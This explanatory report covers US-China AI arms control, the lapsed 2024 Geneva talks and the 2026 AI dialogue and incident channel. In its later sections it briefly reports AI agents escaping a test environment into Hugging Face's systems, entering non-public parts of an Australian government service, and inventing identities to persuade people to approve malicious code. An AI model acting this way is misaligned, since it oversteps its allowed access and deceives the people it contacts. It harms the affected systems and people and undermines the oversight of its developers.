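# AI Arms Control and Crisis Communication Between the United States and China

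## What are AI arms control and crisis communication?

AI arms control means agreement between states to limit the development, deployment or use of artificial intelligence. Governments may make these limits binding through a treaty or only declare them. Crisis communication covers the links and procedures governments use to reach each other quickly when something dangerous has happened or appears to have happened. For AI, both center on the United States and China, which are military rivals and far ahead of every other country in the technology. Their officials first met for talks on AI in May 2024, but the two countries have no treaty limiting it.

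### Limits, confidence-building and communication

People often use "arms control" to mean much more than limits on weapons. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), for example, include caps on weapons, restrictions on their spread, measures that make military capabilities more transparent, and verification, meaning how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. These measures require very different things of a government, so two states that would never accept a cap may still be willing to exchange information.

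A limit restricts what a state may have or do. The New START treaty of 2010 capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. A limit on AI could apply to capabilities, for example by capping the computing power that a developer may use to train a model, or to uses. The lightest kind of limit on use is a human-control pledge, a statement that people, not AI, will make a given kind of decision. Presidents Biden and Xi made one about nuclear weapons in November 2024. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such pledges are weak, but they still count as arms control. EUNPDC, a European consortium on non-proliferation and disarmament, teaches that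 arms control ranges from negotiated treaties to non-binding commitments by a single state.

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and some AI models to China. They hold back Chinese AI, but they differ from arms control because the United States imposes them without China's agreement.

A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that rivals will misread each other, but does not limit their capabilities. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, defines these measures as actions that states take to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. A state can take one alone. For AI, an obvious candidate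 is sharing methods for testing models, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes as part of the plan for the new US-China talks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends starting with confidence-building because it may be too early for agreed limits on AI.

Crisis communication deals with unplanned events. Its standard tool is the hotline, a direct link between governments or militaries that both sides keep ready for emergencies. Washington and Moscow set up theirs, a teleprinter line, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled. Many writers count the hotline as a confidence-building measure, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute does in its summary of a paper on generative AI and international security. But its practical demands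 differ from those of a measure like launch notification, which an official can draft days ahead, because a hotline has to carry news that the sender may barely understand to someone awake and senior enough to act on it.

The channel for AI incident warnings that the United States and China agreed to establish in September 2026 is crisis communication in this sense. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone". Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a more modest version in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The relevant agencies on each side would first name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism.

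Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state to anything, but Track 2 talks can continue while governments are not speaking. Scientists can also use Track 2 to work through technical questions before officials take them up. Xiao thinks experts have already done much of this technical work, and that the main remaining obstacles are political.

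Two governments can set up a crisis communication channel without trusting each other or agreeing to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when each was preparing for nuclear war with the other, and first agreed to cap their long-range missiles nine years later. A government that receives a warning through a channel can doubt it, compare it with its own intelligence, or ignore it.

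Limits carry more risk, because a state that respects a cap while its rival cheats ends up worse off than if it had signed nothing. It will therefore usually want some way to check compliance. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms needed intensive monitoring by both sides, with custom-built hardware. States sometimes sign limits they cannot check, but the record is not encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons program for years after joining it.

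Communication may lead to limits, but it does not have to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a route that begins with transparency and joint declarations between Washington and Beijing and later brings in other states, but offers it only as a hypothetical scenario. A hotline can also operate for decades without leading to further agreements.

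### Why AI is hard to fit into arms control

Most proposals for limits concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. This definition is hard to write into a treaty because the models it covers change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, with a score of 126 on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139, and Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-4. A limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's level of computation would therefore have allowed R1, even though it was more capable.

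Governments own their nuclear warheads and can promise to dismantle them, but private firms build AI systems, so a government that promises to limit AI must make companies comply. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China has more developers to supervise. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three leading American firms with dozens of Chinese ones. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who best understand frontier models work in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, but officials have the power to manage a national crisis. That gap affects a hotline as much as a treaty, because the official who answers may be unable to judge what the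 message means.

The same technology also has both civilian and military uses. An inspector who finds a missile silo learns something about its owner's intentions, but a data center looks much the same from the outside whether it is running a chatbot, a search for new drugs or a military planning system. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that possession of AI gives little evidence of how a state plans to use it, which makes lying easier. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese programs to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and education, alongside a long-standing effort by the military and security agencies to use it for defense and attack. American defense contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. A strict cap on general-purpose models would also restrict their use in factories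 and hospitals, which gives both countries more to lose by agreeing to one.

A model is also software. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Many developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall them afterward. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Even if no one else obtains a model's weights, its capabilities can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

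Software also changes quickly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, updated it in May, and released two more models, V3.1 and V3.2, before the end of the year. By comparison, the first US-Soviet negotiations on strategic arms took two and a half years.

Péczeli (2024) concludes that arms control can help states manage their competition in emerging technologies, including AI, but cannot limit the development of those technologies. That seems right for AI models but less clearly so for the hardware. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the data centers that house them in large numbers are big enough to study by satellite, which is why many proposals for limits start with computing power. It is harder to say whether either government could check such a limit well enough to rely on it.

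### Models and computing in late 2026

Frontier models now work as agents: they pursue long tasks with little supervision, using software tools and writing and running code. Their skill at hacking most directly concerns security officials. Xiao cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which assesses a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test measured whether a model, given a software flaw, can build a complete working attack on it. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 percent,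 against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models.

Other measures put the two countries much closer. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Stanford University's AI Index similarly had the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today (2026). Measured in time, the gap looks larger. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

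The gap between American and Chinese models can be measured in percentages or in months. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about 5 percent below OpenAI's best model when both came out in December 2025, but it also scored below a model OpenAI had released that April. Months are probably the better measure for arms control, since they indicate how long a lead would last if one side stopped, but they can still mislead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through routes such as smuggled chips and distillation. If American companies slowed down, that part might slow too.

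The American lead is far wider in computing power. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, which has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied roughly a third of it through 2025, and the low and high estimates differ more than fivefold, but no plausible correction would close the gap with the United States. An equal ceiling on computing power would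 therefore constrain the United States much more than China, and a high ceiling might not constrain China at all.

As of December 2026, no treaty between the United States and China limits AI, and their leaders' understandings on human control are only declarations. The two governments have established a regular AI Dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and have agreed to set up the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one.

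## What did the Biden-era AI talks achieve, and why did they lapse?

The two governments held one meeting on AI during Joe Biden's presidency, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. It produced no agreement and no channel for emergencies. Three months later they agreed in principle to meet again, but Biden left office in January 2025 before they did. The meeting's longer-term effect is harder to judge. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and some observers trace that pledge to the Geneva meeting.

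### From Woodside to Geneva

On November 15, 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Biden stressed that their countries were in competition, according to the White House's own summary of the meeting, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The readout also describes the leaders discussing where they might cooperate and affirming a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety through government talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result because the form and content of the talks remained unclear, and judged the Chinese version vaguer still. China's state news agency announced the agreement in a two-sentence item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

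Biden told reporters that American and Chinese AI experts would meet to discuss risk and safety. The next day, The Washington Times (2023) reported that critics were already warning that the Chinese government was not trustworthy.

In public, the two presidents committed only to talks, but the leaders may have had something more ambitious in mind. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, appeared convinced at Woodside that the two capitals needed a "red phone" for AI emergencies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that both men believed in cooperation "at a conceptual level". But Sullivan thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

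Those talks took six months to arrange. Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in late January 2024 to follow up on the summit, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024). Other commitments from Woodside moved faster. U.S. and Chinese defense officials had met in Washington early that month, and a joint working group on narcotics held its first meeting on January 30. The AI talks had no public date until late April, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that they would take place within weeks.

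### The Geneva talks

American officials kept public expectations low. On the day of the meeting, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) quoted one who described it as an exchange of views on technical risks and expected no joint statement. The two sides would also discuss how they defined "risk" and "safety", which mattered in practice partly because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Drawing on experience as a US diplomat, Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that shared words can hide different aims. One government may mean protecting users, while the other means protecting its own technology industry and national security from foreigners.

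The Chinese agenda was wider and let either side raise any issue it liked. The Foreign Ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their colleagues came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Commerce Department administers the export controls on chips, and it housed the new US AI Safety Institute,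 which became CAISI in 2025.

Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led for China. The department published the Chinese readout on its WeChat account, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it. Yang's delegation included officials from five other bodies:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
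- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the economic planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots and other generative AI
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

The two governments issued no joint text. The table sets the American readout beside the official English version of the Chinese one, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

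| | American readout (White House) | Chinese readout (CGTN) |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A meeting on AI risk and safety | The "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| Development | AI should benefit developing and developed countries, which requires safe systems | Ways to promote AI's development |
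| Global rules | Continue building consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Common ground | None beyond the exchange of views | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Next steps | The United States sees a need for open lines of communication | Both sides remain committed to what the presidents agreed in 2023 |
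| Military or nuclear AI | No mention | No mention |

The White House's account of the Geneva meeting left out China's complaint about export controls, and the Foreign Ministry's left out the American complaint about misuse of AI. The White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Only the Chinese side claimed any common ground, which was that AI has both opportunities and risks, a point that was already obvious before the meeting.

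The two sides were closer on global rules than the table suggests. The American wording about safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development closely follows the title of a UN General Assembly resolution that the United States sponsored in March 2024 and China co-sponsored. The governments disagreed more about who should write the rules than about the general principles.

The Chinese also called the meeting the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implies that they expected more. But neither government announced a date for a second, named a contact point or assigned anyone a task. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted a month later that the meeting had produced no concrete decisions, as expected, though both governments had expressed satisfaction with it.

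In 2026, four attendees gave The Times a less favorable account of the meeting. They said the large American delegation had arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. In their account, the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The official Han quoted had sounded less hopeful, but the delegation could have expected no agreement and still hoped for a serious conversation. The attendees were also speaking two years later, knowing that no second round had followed. The Times did not name them, and their account reads like the American side's version of the day.

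### Military AI and the nuclear pledge

Some press coverage in May 2024 suggested that the Geneva talks were about weapons. Before the talks, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, quoted Paul Scharre of CNAS, who said that Washington had pledged in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons use and that China's military had not. Scharre thought human control of nuclear weapons was "a low bar to clear" for an agreement.

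The Americans did want such a pledge, and on May 2 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had publicly called on China and Russia to make one. But the record of the Geneva talks gives little support to the idea that they were mainly about military AI. Neither government mentioned military AI in its readout or listed its defense ministry among the participants. Someone may well have raised nuclear weapons under "other issues", but a meeting mainly about military AI would probably have included defense officials.

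The May meeting in Geneva may still have helped produce the pledge that Biden and Xi announced in Lima that November. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, credits the meeting with producing it. Kimmel refers to a working group on nuclear command and control that the two governments launched in 2024, which would have been a more direct route. The order of events fits both accounts, but officials might have reached the pledge without Geneva, especially since the Americans were already pressing for it in public. Sullivan told The Times that the pledge was "a breaking of the seal", meaning that it showed the two countries could agree on something about AI.

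Former officials still see nuclear risk as a more promising topic than most. Kimmel asked seven Americans who had taken part in official US-China dialogues to rate 12 possible topics for AI safety talks. They gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than 50 percent chance of a productive dialogue. Six people involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Both groups were small, and Kimmel found many of the participants through professional contacts, but the difference suggests that taking part in official talks with China tends to lower expectations.

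### The second round that never took place

The best chance for another meeting came when Sullivan held talks with Wang in Beijing on August 27 and 28, 2024. Afterward, China Daily (2024) carried a Chinese report that they had agreed to arrange a video call between regional military commanders and a second round of the AI dialogue, both "at an appropriate time". News coverage, including Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, attributed the promise of a second round to Beijing.

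Sullivan raised the subject again with Xi on August 29. They discussed further work on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

The military call took place within two weeks, on September 10, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command. The two governments never set a date for the second AI meeting. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November, they reviewed work on AI-related risks since Woodside, according to the White House, but by then Donald Trump had won the US election and Biden's administration had about two months left.

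Beijing may never have intended to hold the second round soon, or at all. The phrase "at an appropriate time" commits a government to very little. Kimmel observes that either side may want to be seen talking without wanting to do anything, for example to add an item to a thin list of summit results or to look like a responsible power. Still, China was willing to suspend talks openly. In July 2024 it suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, yet six weeks later it endorsed another round on AI.

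### Why the talks lapsed

Most explanations for why the talks lapsed better explain why the Geneva meeting went badly. The two problems are connected, but the Chinese government agreed to a second meeting despite the disappointing first one.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. The delegation lists only partly support this. Four of the six Chinese bodies dealt with technology, industry or economic planning, and the two Americans in charge were national security officials. But a list of agencies does not show who came or how much they spoke, and the ministries may have sent generalists. The choice of Yang as chair is better evidence for Singer's point. Yang's department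 manages relations with the United States, so the Chinese government seems to have treated the talks mainly as part of that relationship and only secondarily as a discussion of AI.

Sullivan puts more weight on Chinese doubt about the risks themselves. He told The Times that Chinese officials were not as "AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) was coming and would change everything. They therefore found talk of losing control of AI abstract and not very relevant to how China was using it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, is skeptical. He told the paper that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that their companies are behind more because of a shortage of computing power than a lack of interest.

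Remler's evidence comes mostly from 2026 and concerns companies, so it does not establish what Chinese officials believed two years earlier. But two weeks before the Woodside summit, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden administration official, however, suggests in the magazine article *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that China voices concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad".

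Suspicion of American motives explains China's behavior in Geneva at least as well as disbelief in the danger does. Sullivan thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". An official who suspects a trap has good reason to call the danger theoretical, even if he privately believes it is real. AI Safety in China quotes a similar worry from Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who wrote in 2026 that China would not accept a passive role in safety frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Some of the doubt about the danger was probably real too, but it has since faded. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's.

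The evidence on export controls is the most consistent. China's Foreign Ministry protested them in its readout, attendees recall the subject dominating the meeting, and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), from Chinese state media, blamed US "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. Washington could conceivably have eased its controls on advanced chips in exchange for Beijing's promise of stronger safety measures. Singer, who opposes such a "chips for safety" deal, notes that it was rejected in 2024.

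Accounts differ on how far the Chinese pushed the point. People familiar with the talks told the magazine that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until the United States lifted the controls. In their readouts, however, both governments reported an exchange of views on risk and how to manage it. Polite wording in a readout may make a few prepared statements sound like a discussion, but a complete refusal would be hard to reconcile with either government's account.

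The export controls alone do not explain the lapse, because they predated the talks. Washington imposed them in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, less than a month before Xi agreed to the talks. They were still in force when China endorsed a second round. AllSides, a news digest, notes that the Biden administration tightened them again before leaving office. This probably made another round less likely, but the largest of those changes came in December 2024 and January 2025, when there was little time left for a meeting anyway.

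The American election fits the dates better. Biden had dropped out of the race in July 2024, so when Sullivan reached Beijing in August, Chinese officials were dealing with an administration that had five months left. They had good reason to wait for the next one, though no public evidence shows that they delayed for this reason. A week after Geneva, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had already warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

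Sullivan told The Times that during the transition he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but that their approach was "far more laissez-faire" and they did not seem very interested. Sullivan has an interest in blaming his successors, and he had not managed to hold a second meeting himself. Still, his account is consistent with AI Safety in China's report that the governments held no formal discussions of AI risks for two years after Geneva.

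The AI talks had no schedule, so the Trump administration could end them without cancelling anything. They also had little permanent support on the American side. Chhabra worked on the president's own staff, where senior posts usually change hands with the presidency, and Center was only an acting envoy. Remler has since left government, and in September 2026 *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026) described Center as a former diplomat. Yang's department, by contrast, is a permanent part of the Foreign Ministry and could have continued the talks whoever was in charge. The video call that Sullivan and Wang arranged in August had permanent support on both sides because it linked two military commands that would exist under any president.

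## How did the talks restart in 2026, and what has been agreed?

American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks of Donald Trump's second term in New York on September 20, 2026, more than two years after the Geneva talks. Within a week, the two governments published almost identical texts that set up the AI Dialogue and promised a channel for AI incidents. The AI passage in each is only three sentences long. Both texts called for another exchange in November, but by early December no public report had confirmed that it had taken place or that the channel was working.

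### The gap in 2025 and what ended it

The two governments kept talking in 2025, but trade dominated the relationship. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Trump and Xi met twice and spoke by phone five times between Trump's return to office and the end of his visit to Beijing in May 2026. The first of those meetings, in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, followed months of rising tariffs and new Chinese curbs on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons.

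The two governments pursued separate AI policies. In July 2025 the White House published a strategy called *Winning the Race*, and three days later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China, as Berkowitz notes, so he needs a strong reason to discuss shared dangers with Beijing.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Attackers value such flaws because no fix exists until the software's maker learns of them. Security officials could picture this danger much more easily than the runaway AI that the Americans had raised in Geneva. American and Chinese organizations also run much of the same software, so a tool that finds flaws in it threatens both countries.

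It is unclear how much the announcement contributed to the restart. Trump and Xi agreed to AI talks about a month later, but Trump had been planning a trip to Beijing since Busan, so the two would have met anyway. Trade had brought about the summit, and Mythos probably helped put AI on the agenda. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai put more weight on continuity, arguing that both governments still saw practical value in communicating about AI, although their rivalry over chips, frontier models and computing infrastructure had not eased.

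### The Beijing summit in May

Trump's visit to China in mid-May was the first by a US president since 2017. On May 17, the White House published a detailed *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results, which it called "historic deals" with China. The results included an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the return of some American poultry to the Chinese market. The White House did not mention AI in the fact sheet.

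When a reporter asked about the subject two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo's stated reason was that the two leading AI powers should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not mention Mythos or any other model.

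The White House left the agreement out of its fact sheet, but the administration had not kept it secret. Guo was confirming earlier remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The White House may have omitted the agreement because it presented the fact sheet as a list of benefits for American workers, farmers and industry.

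Still, it meant there was no American text to compare with the Chinese one. Guo said that the presidents had agreed to talks. Lim and Kok (2026) wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the presidents had discussed the idea without formalizing it. Both can be accurate because, as at Woodside in 2023, the leaders had agreed to talk but had not publicly settled when, at what level or about what.

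Specialists were not very impressed at the time. Stanford University's DigiChina project gathered reactions in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and its editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new dialogue channels. One contributor, the sociologist Junmin Wang, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on the central issues of science and technology.

### From a dialogue to an alert system

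Preparations became public on July 21, when Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Four of its sources said that Bessent would lead for the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, did not expect a first meeting to solve any major problems. He thought the two sides would try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model. The two governments have not published any agreed definitions.

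Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on July 17 (Asia Times, 2026). The timing weakens this explanation, because Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months before the conference.

The behavior of American models that summer is a better explanation, at least for the alert system that the United States later proposed. According to EconoTimes, in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, though OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, as Lim and Kok describe. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities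 and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

In May, as far as the public record shows, the presidents had agreed only to a dialogue. By September the United States also wanted a way to send warnings. The summer's three incidents may have prompted this, although that is an inference. All three involved American models, so Washington had reason to think it might be the first to need such a system. An OpenAI agent that can break into an Australian government service by accident could do the same to a Chinese one, and Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American attack.

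Other events that summer made talks harder. The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, and considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious" distillation. Beijing denied the accusation.

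Politicians in both countries also suspected that talk of AI danger served the other side. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, which he argued would require cooperation between the United States and China. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. ChinaTechNews reports that China's leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

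### The New York talks

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters on September 20. They mainly discussed trade, and Xinhua's short report ended with one sentence saying the two teams had also held dialogues on AI. But the state newspaper that carried the report put AI in the headline, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026).

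Bessent told reporters that the two governments now had an AI dialogue and might meet again in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how this would work, Lim and Kok reported. This appears to be the first time an official publicly mentioned what became the incident channel.

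The officials who met in Geneva were lower-ranking and discussed only AI. In New York, a cabinet secretary and a vice premier discussed it during trade talks. They had far more authority to make a deal, and they were already meeting regularly, so they did not have to find a date, which Biden's officials had been unable to do. But neither man's main job concerns AI, and the little that either government published does not show how much time they spent on it.

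George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that the meeting was a success because both sides had committed to keep talking. He expected substantive progress only after they had built trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thought the two sides could set up the alert system before then, since it depends more on shared vulnerability than on trust. Sun said it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for managing AI crises. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, agreed that the system would be easy to achieve but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively.

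### The Washington texts

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, his first trip there in more than a decade. On September 24 he told Trump that their countries could continue the AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews. At the Geneva talks, the United States had complained about AI misuse.

The White House released its results on September 25 in a second *Fact Sheet* (2026). China published its own list the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh of the eight items.

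The two governments issued separate readouts, not a joint statement, but the passages on AI match almost word for word. Each has a sentence on the dialogue, which is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", then one on the next exchange and one on the incident channel. The readouts after Geneva had almost no wording in common. Officials must have negotiated the wording this time, so the few differences deserve attention.

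The obvious difference is the name of the technology. The White House referred to the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He had announced the new name in a speech at the United Nations on September 22, in which he also rejected international control of AI, according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

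The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this agreement or use the term. On September 29, a Chinese spokesperson still offered to maintain exchanges through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", in the words of the Beijing Review (2026) headline. Xi may have accepted Trump's term in conversation, but his government has not adopted it in public.

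The term "super intelligence" (SI) has no settled meaning. Researchers generally use it for AI that far exceeds human abilities, while the White House uses it for AI in general. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The United States had therefore agreed to a channel for "SI incidents" before it had a legal definition of SI. If the definition covers only the most capable models, American officials could understand the channel's purpose more narrowly than their Chinese counterparts do.

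The texts also differ on timing. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026". Only the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October. The difference may just be loose drafting, and a meeting in November would have satisfied both versions.

A third difference is that the White House said the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while China said they "agree on the establishment" of it. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, however, which implies that they counted an earlier one, almost certainly the New York meeting. Both said only that they had agreed to establish the incident channel.

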